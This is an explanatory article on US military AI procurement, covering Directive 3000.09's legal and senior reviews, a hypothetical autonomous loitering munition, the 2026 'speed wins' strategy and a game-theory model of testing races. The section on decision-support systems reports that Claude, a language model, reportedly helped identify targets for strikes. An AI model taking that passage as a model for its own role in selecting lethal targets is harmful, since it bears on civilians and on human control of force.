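# Military AI procurement and the pace of safety review for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

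## What is being bought, and what is checked before it is used

Military AI procurement is the purchase by armed forces of weapons and software in which a computer helps find, choose and strike targets. Purchases range from small drones, bought thousands at a time, to general-purpose language models that sort through intelligence. Many armed forces put these systems through trials, a legal check or a policy approval before troops use them, but people disagree about whether those checks keep up with the buying. Some want to field systems first and learn from their use, some want to redesign review to keep pace with development, and others want legal limits or bans. Some people go further and see military AI as a possible cause of catastrophe or even human extinction.

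The United States is the best-documented case. In 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of expendable drones within two years, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon has since reorganized around such purchases. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo that gives the command until October 1, 2027 to reach its first operational capability.

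### Four kinds of system

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sorts systems mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

With a remotely operated weapon, a person in another location controls the platform throughout. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper drone over a satellite link, picks a target on a screen and can guide a missile to it by keeping a laser on it. A semi-autonomous weapon operates on its own once a person has chosen the target. The soldier who fires a Javelin anti-tank missile locks its seeker onto a particular vehicle, and the missile steers itself after launch.

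The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage ..." One long-standing example is the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships that can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without a sailor choosing the target. Hicks cited it in 2023 as an example of the autonomy the department has been building into its systems for decades. Sailors can stop the gun, so it is "operator-supervised," a category the directive includes among autonomous weapons.

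Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets for a person to approve, but do not fire weapons themselves. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is a current example. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report from NOTUS, says that Claude can help troops identify likely targets and that it reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a stand-alone tool of this kind. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes closing that gap by redefinition.

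A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator has chosen the individual target or what the Department of Defense calls a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of tanks. Its software may still search for possible targets, track them, prioritize them, time the shot and home in. A model of tank does not qualify as a specific target group. The same munition can therefore be semi-autonomous when an operator sends it after the four tanks at a given crossroads and autonomous when an operator sends it after any tank of that model within ten kilometers.

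### Three checks, three questions

"Review" can mean several things in this field, and conflating them causes much confusion. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three processes in the American system.

In a weapons review, lawyers decide whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. The United States has carried out these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 5000.01, the department's basic acquisition policy, requires them today. Lawyers check whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright, whether it causes injuries beyond any military purpose, and whether it can be aimed at a specific military target. A weapon that passes can still be used in an unlawful attack, so commanders must apply the law each time they use it.

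Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own method and does not have to publish the result. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so its reviews are based on Defense Department policy.

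In the senior review, top officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets the Pentagon's own standards for autonomy, first before development and again before fielding. This policy judgment is in addition to the legal one. A lawful weapon could still fail it, for example because its operators cannot tell from the controls what it is about to do.

Test and evaluation is the engineering work meant to establish what a system can do, where it fails and under which conditions. In developmental trials, engineers look for faults while the design can still change. In operational trials, troops use the system under realistic conditions, with someone playing the enemy. The related terms "verification" and "validation" recur in the documents. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job.

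Wood and Hamilton note that all three processes draw on the same evidence. The senior officials and the lawyer who must judge whether a munition can distinguish a tank from a tractor have little to go on except the trials. Limited testing therefore weakens the other two checks, even when both take place on schedule.

### One munition, from requirement to fielding

The Lapwing is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. A soldier launches it from a truck and marks a box on a map. For forty minutes, a camera and an image classifier search the box for one type of mobile air-defense launcher. When the classifier reports a match, the Lapwing attacks without human confirmation, because the army expects enemy jamming to cut the radio link.

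The army states a requirement to destroy launchers in places where radio does not work. The Lapwing is autonomous by definition because it will hunt a type of target rather than a launcher that a person has picked out. If the program's managers are unsure whether the weapon needs the senior review, their service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice. The group has representatives from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

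**Before development.** The first senior review falls before what the directive calls formal development. For the largest programs that phase begins at "Milestone B," the formal decision to start engineering the product; for others it begins after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The Department of Defense requires them to verify seven things:

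- The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."
- The weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise break off or go back to an operator. With its link jammed, the Lapwing cannot ask anyone, so it has to break off.
- The design and the plan for using it take account of risks to anything that is not a target.
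- Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep down both the chance of failure and the damage a failure would do.
- Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.
- Plans exist to follow the department's five AI principles of 2020, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary weapons review.

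On a large program, the main development contract follows Milestone B, though companies often do early design and prototype work under contract well before then. Signing a contract does not itself trigger a senior review. The weapons review is tied more closely to the purchase, because the military services must ensure that lawyers review any intended acquisition, procurement or modification of such a weapon.

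Engineers and then troops test the Lapwing against decoys, camouflage, bad weather and jamming. The directive requires a search for "unanticipated emergent behavior," meaning behavior that nobody designed in, and proof that the services can quickly reprogram the system's algorithms on new data. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for operational tests and approves the test plans for major programs and any others on that office's oversight list. Systems not on the list must still go through testing, whichever purchasing route the program takes.

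In the second senior review, held before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel, which now judges results instead of plans. Trials must have shown that operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual controls, doctrine and training. The services must have installed the protections against tampering and cyberattack, and must have monitoring in place that will catch changes in the battlefield or the incoming data. Officials must see that the military can correct unintended behavior fast enough, and the final weapons review must be complete.

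Checks continue after a unit receives the Lapwing. Changes to the software after the first operational trials call for further testing. If the army retrains the classifier to identify supply trucks as targets too, the set of targets may differ so much from the approved one that the weapon must go through both stages of senior review again.

The directive's definition of "fielding" matters for fast purchases. It covers making a weapon available for operational use by any acquisition route, expressly including prototyping efforts, so a weapon labelled a "prototype" is still subject to review once a unit relies on it in operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The directive calls for both reviews where the department will develop a weapon and then field it, which implies that a munition bought finished from a company might face only the second.

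The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," but it sets no threshold and leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

### Exemptions, the waiver and two things the directive lacks

The Department of Defense exempts many weapons from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire on objects and not people; for bases and crewed platforms, the attack must also be sudden or massed. The last exemption covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. All of these weapons still go through testing and legal review, and acquisition rules must require program offices to document why a weapon qualifies.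 The Lapwing would not qualify for any exemption, but a nearly identical weapon that brought down incoming drones over an airbase, with a supervisor able to stop it, probably would.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance with a laser. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add another requirement.

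When a weapon does need senior review, the officials involved may still ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause is one sentence long and contains no test of urgency or expiry date.

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any class of weapon. Its closest thing to a prohibition is in the box at the bottom of its flow chart, under which officials may not develop or field a system that fails its review. A weapon that selected people as targets would need the senior review, because the defensive exemptions cover only objects, but the directive would not rule it out.

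The policy also does not require a "human in the loop," meaning a person who approves each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 text had no such requirement, and the 2023 text does not contain the phrase either. The policy instead requires that systems be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment." In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within the weapon. A commander who studies the area, decides that the Lapwing suits it and orders the launch may have exercised all the judgment the policy requires. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) confirms that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the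 weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, according to the directive, the military has never used autonomous capabilities without a person in the loop. That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. An amendment in 2017 made only administrative changes, and Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, whose author led the group that drafted the original, treats the January 2023 reissue as the first major update. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its successor differ on these points:

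| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who approves fielding | The same three | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
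| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on uncrewed platforms only if a lost radio link could not lead the weapon to pick new targets | Exempt if they have no autonomous mode |
| Defensive weapons | Exempt for crewed platforms and installations; no human targets | Also exempt for networked defense and for defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; objects only |
| Bounds on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
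| Modified weapons | No separate rule on when a new review is due | New review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Waiver | Everything except the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the reissue grew from 15 pages to 24. Experts it cited thought the flow chart and working group turned a vague process into one officials could follow, without adding major new limits on development. The Arms Control Association likewise thought the revision was meant to help autonomous projects advance by clarifying the path to approval. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, conceded that the department was serious about having a process but called the result an inadequate response to the risks.

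A comparison of the 2012 and 2023 texts supports most of this, though the changes tightened review in some ways and loosened it in others. The 2023 text added limits on area, an account of risks to non-targets, a monitoring regime and the AI principles to the conditions for approval, but it somewhat narrowed the set of weapons that must meet them. The clearest loss is the old clause on lost radio links. Under the 2012 text, an armed drone that might start choosing its own targets when its link failed needed senior approval even if its makers called it semi-autonomous. The 2023 exemption depends on whether anyone *intends* the weapon to work autonomously.

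The change to the waiver is probably less alarming than it looks. A waiver under the 2023 text lifts the senior officials' duty to verify that lawyers have finished their review, but the services must still conduct that review under another part of the same directive and under Directive 5000.01.

The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists recorded it at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator," while the 2023 definition has only "operator." This edit did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

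### The 2026 update

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, mostly about adopting AI faster in national security, that reopened the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS observed that the policy had never been on a fixed cycle before. It specifies little about the update's content, only that the new text should keep up with AI capabilities, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while requiring systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum includes no instruction to keep or drop the senior review.

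Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected within a week. In a June 12 letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he argued that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, that allies might then restrict American use of their bases, and that an adversary might deliberately cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He asked for answers by June 26 and had none when NOTUS spoke to him later that month. Horowitz, who had since left government, was less worried about the rewrite and trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. Outside the department, the argument was partly about definitions, which Tan discusses in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

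The deadline passed three months ago, but as of December 5, 2026, there is no public report of a revised directive, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. On September 23, twenty days after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as a current requirement. The November 30 memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent reported it, contains no reference to a new version. The department may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. Congress could learn of a revision before the public does, because a fiscal year 2024 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and to explain it.

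The episode also shows that the senior review has little protection, because it is department policy, which the secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A Senate committee took up the problem in 2026 and approved a bill that, according to NOTUS, would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the bill.

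### How much the public can see

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Human Rights Watch noted that congressional researchers knew of none that year either. The review process had therefore gone unused for those years. The military had operated the Phalanx for decades, but this supervised gun falls within the defensive exemption because it protects crewed ships from missiles.

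After the 2023 reissue, the department stopped answering "none" and declined to comment. DefenseScoop asked repeatedly over several months which systems had entered the review and whether any had passed. The department replied that it could not discuss the process for any particular weapon, and gave no reason. One senior official told a conference in August 2023 that the process had started under the new rules but the details were "not unclassified." By June 2026 the outlet still found the department "largely unforthcoming." According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

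Congress requires the secretary to send the defense committees a comprehensive report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the secretary must also notify Congress of any waiver. Unless these documents are released, outsiders cannot tell how many weapons have entered the senior review, how many were rejected, or how long a decision takes.

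## The case for fielding first

Outsiders cannot tell how long the Pentagon's checks take, but its current leaders are sure they take too long. In their view, a delay can lead to deaths just as a faulty weapon can, though less visibly, and officials who ask for more trials should have to consider what happens to troops in the meantime. Hegseth turned this view into orders on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

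### The January strategy

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins," and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it want. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk, so he stated a priority without giving evidence for it.

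Part of the strategy concerns everyday software, such as GenAI.mil, a site meant to give the department's three million personnel access to commercial models. Other parts directly concern combat. Among the seven "pace-setting projects," Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Each project has one accountable leader, who had six months to get a first version to a user for a demonstration.

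Hegseth also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion," which puts a company that cannot keep up at a disadvantage. He argued that models improve so fast that one a few months old is already behind. Security approval, integration with military software and any testing have to fit into those 30 days, and he set no minimum for testing.

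The strategy's passage on "blockers" lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, security authorizations, contracting and hiring. Hegseth wrote of eliminating "blockers to" these things, which could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a long wait for a range. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which makes testing itself look like an obstacle. He told officials to weigh such trade-offs as if the country were at war.

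The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning the department's own rules, and send other obstacles up the chain for immediate decision. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programs, which Congress requires by law. Directive 3000.09 and the American practice of legal weapons reviews, however, are only department policy. Hegseth named neither, and the directive's own waiver clause gives that power to the deputy secretary, so it is unclear whether the board could set aside a senior review on its own authority. The arrangement is awkward in any case, because the under secretary is now responsible for removing what slows a program down while also overseeing developmental testing and sitting on the first senior review panel.

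In a January speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth called the group a "SWAT team" and said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks," according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also redefined "responsible AI" as truthful systems that the department uses securely and lawfully, and said the days of "equitable AI" were over. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons programs to plan for the five AI principles of 2020, one of which is that AI be equitable.

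The Department of War will also track how fast each project deploys, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and will base future funding mainly on use and mission impact. "Mission impact" could in principle include a system's mistakes, but Hegseth did not order a separate count of them. He also ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms, which started a separate dispute with the companies.

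### Assurance in NSPM-11

Five months later President Trump endorsed the same policy in more careful language. NSPM-11, the June 5 memorandum that reopened Directive 3000.09, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and has four "pillars." Under "adoption," agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, broadly available. Under "adaptation," they buy commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers and fit it to the task. The Pentagon had reached agreements with eight AI companies by May to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

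The White House uses "accountability" in a narrow sense that covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the constitutional rights of Americans. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting limits in those areas. Civilians in a war zone have to rely on a general duty, under the remaining pillar, to operate AI within applicable law.

That pillar, "assurance," is the part of the memorandum that matters most for testing. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one keeps performing when conditions change, even in ways its designers didn't plan for. A steerable system's internal behavior can be shaped toward a set of objectives, and a controllable system can be monitored and corrected. The Lapwing, the hypothetical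 munition from the previous section, could be reliable in desert trials but not robust enough to work in snow. It would also be hard to monitor or correct whenever jamming cut its link.

Trump also ordered "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. He gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for this work, and asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* welcomes the standard but warns that its value depends on the means to verify it, which would include independent evaluation and the range.

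Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a decisive move from governance first to adoption first. Breaking Defense pointed out that the memorandum also stresses legal accountability and technical testing. Both readings fit the text. Advocates of speed can cite the memorandum as evidence that fielding first need not mean skipping tests. It is also in tension with the January strategy, because Trump made testing a duty, whereas Hegseth had put it in a passage about obstacles. Trump's order should prevail, since he told the secretary to bring all relevant policy into line with it.

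### Four premises

Behind these documents is an argument with four premises, and they are not equally strong.

If rivals will field AI and autonomous systems at their own pace whatever Washington does, American caution makes nobody safer and leaves American forces worse off. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of fielding these systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." A 2026 Department of War memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, says adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and concedes that the United States has been "slow to field" them at scale.

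Using a weapon in combat teaches more than testing it in trials. On a test range, colleagues play the enemy and follow a plan. A real opponent changes frequencies, finds new ways to hide vehicles and studies the wreckage of recently downed weapons. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, told reporters in April that drones and counter-drone systems now evolve "in a timeframe of weeks," according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). At that pace, a year of trials might certify a weapon against a threat that no longer exists. Hegseth proposes instead to give operators the systems, collect feedback "within days not years," and send out updates faster than the enemy adapts.

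This argument has considerable merit, but combat use reveals some faults much better than others. Operators notice quickly when a drone loses its link or misses, but they may never learn that it hit the wrong target. If a Lapwing dives into a tractor that its classifier misclassified as a missile launcher, and nobody can reach the site, the strike may be recorded as a success and developers may train the next version of the classifier on it. Field use can replace trials only where somebody can establish afterwards what the target was.

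*People die when weapons are fielded late.* When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of April 2, 2026, the search for its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS cites the rescue as both a moral and an economic reason to send machines instead of people into the most dangerous places. The argument for fielding early is strongest for defenses against drones. A base commander still waiting for a jammer or an interceptor has to face an attack without it, and a weapon that fires only at incoming drones puts fewer people at risk than one that hunts vehicles on the ground.

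*Better targeting can spare civilians.* NSPM-11 states that AI, "when adopted appropriately," can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians," but it cites no evidence. The argument is still serious. An army that holds the Lapwing back for six months of trials keeps fighting in the meantime, perhaps by shelling the place where somebody saw a launcher an hour ago. The fair comparison is therefore between the new weapon, faults included, and whatever troops would otherwise use. A review that counts only the harm done by new weapons will favor waiting even when the old ones are worse.

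This last premise, however, needs testing. Whether the Lapwing spares more civilians than artillery depends on how often its classifier errs, under what conditions, and how often commanders would fire each weapon. Somebody has to measure the first two before anyone can claim the benefit. The premise supports fielding a weapon as soon as evidence shows that it beats the alternative, which may well be sooner than a cautious office would like, but it doesn't support fielding one without evidence.

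### From argument to purchases

The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) shows how much money now supports the case for fielding first. The Pentagon created DAWG in 2025 to take over Replicator, the Biden-era drone initiative. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described it as a "pathfinder" whose staff work alongside companies, test drones and the software that coordinates them, and give "live feedback," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

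Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Hurst said reconciliation money suited fast-changing technology because the department has more freedom over when to spend it. Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble, given the elections due in November. Congress has so far been much less generous in the regular budget:

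| Money for the group | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027, regular budget | $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| House appropriators' bill for 2027 | $1 billion |
| Senate appropriators' bill for 2027 | an additional $3 billion |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The senators do not dispute the need. Their committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes slow purchasing of new technology but adds that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not fix it. The $54.6 billion is therefore what the Pentagon wants, and it may never receive most of that money.

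The request consists of research and development money. Whitney explained that the group buys small lots of products that keep changing, whereas a normal program settles on one design and buys it for years. Buying this way does not exempt a weapon from review, because Directive 3000.09 applies however the military buys it.

The counter-drone directive, the first version of which Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, goes further. As Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026), it told approval authorities to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the military's counter-drone work, is to keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for use in weapon safety reviews. A single approval process is meant to cut security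 authorizations from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed testing.

A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Legal reviews continue, and the task force's legal adviser now forwards them to the Pentagon's general counsel. Hegseth removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with the help of a particular deputy general counsel. He also deleted other references to that post, so the edit may have changed only who coordinates the review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

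People on any side of this debate could accept shared hazard data as an improvement, since it spares each base from repeating the same analysis. The record of inaction corrects a real bias, because an official who blocks a useful weapon is seldom blamed for the attack it would have stopped. But Vincent mentions no matching record of approvals that later went wrong. Officials have a reason to approve if they know that superiors will see every refusal but perhaps not every mistaken approval.

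The largest step is organizational. In mid-2026 the Pentagon put both the group and the task force under its new manager for unmanned systems, Breaking Defense reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee was already pressing for a robotic-warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 and told officers that Ukraine's lesson was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants to "fuse procurement with operations," so that front-line units have more say over what the military buys and can get it changed quickly.

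Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the team building the autonomous warfare command. In an open letter summarized in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." They chose to measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution that the military can scale up.

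Their memo of November 30, which Vincent obtained, sets these dates on the way to a first operational capability by October 1, 2027:

- December 4, 2026: send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- December 31, 2026: confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers over acquisition.
- January 7, 2027: send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.

A new unified combatant command needs authorization from Congress. Without legislation, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," so some version of the command could begin work without a vote. It would still need start-up money, which depends on a reconciliation bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

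### How rivals became fast

The case for cutting American review requires both that rivals field AI-enabled weapons quickly and that they are quick because their review is lighter.

The usual Russian example is the V2U, an attack drone that CSIS describes as fully autonomous. Its analysts write that Russia keeps improving the drone "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has." They conclude that the United States cannot learn as fast as Russia by deliberating, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Their paper is inconsistent about what Russia has achieved. In one passage, they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. In an earlier passage, they write that Russia has come closest but that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that takes a goal, plans its route, finds the target and chooses how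 to strike. The earlier passage fits better with the paper's account of the front, where a typical strike by a single small drone involves three to six people and a commander decides whether to attack.

The paper also gives no example of a check that Russia skipped or of the time saved. Russia may well have gained speed by skipping checks, but the published evidence is only an assertion about its attitude.

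Ukraine offers a better-documented case, and a different explanation. Ukrainian forces use software called Delta to see the battlefield and coordinate their drones. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in the Donbas. As needs arose during the war, developers added tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, and analyze live video with AI. Delta takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports to a chatbot. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so users soon find faults and missing features. CSIS has no figure for how long an update takes after a soldier requests it, but its history of Delta shows a short path from request to update, with the needs of ground units determining what developers work on.

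CSIS attributes this success to two choices. Ukraine built the software from the bottom up, and it connected modern drones and sensors first, leaving older equipment and NATO systems for later. Neither choice involves skipping a safety check. Russia followed a similar path, effectively shelving a twenty-year-old plan for a grand command network and turning to tools that grew out of front-line demand, some of them made by civilians.

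In the same account, the American problems come from the opposite choices. The Pentagon started with a broad concept for linking every service, and each service then built its own version. Drone makers ship control software designed for their own products. Much of the effort goes into connecting old systems to each other, and in May 2026 the Army held a sprint with major contractors at Fort Carson to work on this. CSIS blames "the architecture of the effort itself" and does not list testing or legal review among the causes. The Senate Appropriations Committee likewise points to thin munitions stocks, limited industrial capacity, slow purchasing and the failure to absorb battlefield lessons into training.

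Review does slow some things down. Hegseth's counter-drone directive responds to safety reviews and security authorizations that took months, a complaint specific enough to act on. But the evidence does not support the general claim that checks explain the gap between American and Ukrainian speed. Ukraine's developers and soldiers are also fighting for their country's survival, with the enemy a short drive away, an advantage no American reform can copy.

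Public American arguments for speed rest on little evidence about China. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions the country or cites a Chinese weapon, contract or fielding time. The figure of millions of unmanned systems a year combines all adversaries and does not separate autonomous machines from those that a pilot steers. It is good evidence of manufacturing capacity but almost no evidence of how Chinese forces buy or test AI. China may be moving very fast, but these documents lack the facts to support an argument based on how it achieved that speed.

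Additional Protocol I requires its parties, including Russia, Ukraine and China, to review new weapons, but this duty does not bind the United States. Countries can keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell a country that reviews quickly from one that does not review at all.

### If every side cuts testing

Suppose that rivals do gain speed by testing less. It still does not follow that everyone should copy them, as a simple model shows. Two states each decide whether to test in full or to cut testing. A state that cuts testing while the other does not gains an advantage *v* from having weapons sooner, and the other state loses the same amount. Cutting also costs a state *r* in expected failures, such as friendly fire or weapons that do not work. The first state's results are:

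| | Rival tests in full | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests in full** | 0 | −*v* |
| **State cuts testing** | *v* − *r* | −*r* |

If *v* is greater than *r*, cutting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore cut, their advantages cancel out, and each ends up with −*r* instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had cut. If *v* is 5 and *r* is 2, for example, both states act sensibly and each ends up with −2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The argument doesn't assume that machines get out of control, although some people think the same race leads to catastrophe.

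Advocates of speed can accept every step of this argument and still refuse to slow down. In the model, both sides would gain from a bargain, but a state that tests in full alone gets −*v*, the worst result in the table. Each side therefore needs a way to check that the other is keeping the bargain. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would have a much harder time finding out how thoroughly a rival had tested a classifier that its engineers might replace the following week. Advocates would say that until somebody solves that problem, the choice is between −*r* and −*v*.

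Their answer depends on *v* being larger than *r*, which is not obvious. A weapon that fails under jamming or attacks its own side gives little advantage however early it arrives, so an armed force has selfish reasons to test. Horowitz relied on that motive when he said he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. The motive is weaker for harm that falls on others. A defense ministry's estimate of *r* may barely count a civilian killed in another country or a clash started by a malfunction, and a ministry that leaves out such harms will cut testing more than it should.

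The table also leaves out a third choice, which is to save time outside testing. If Ukraine's speed came mainly from close contact between soldiers and developers and from software built for new equipment, another country could gain much of *v* without incurring *r*. CSIS, though impatient with caution, recommends something close to this. It wants the United States to begin experimenting with autonomy at once in its own training and exercises, "in environments the United States controls," and to build systematic evaluation of performance and risk around the AI. None of that counts as fielding, so the military could start before the second senior review without needing a waiver.

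## The case for review that keeps pace with development

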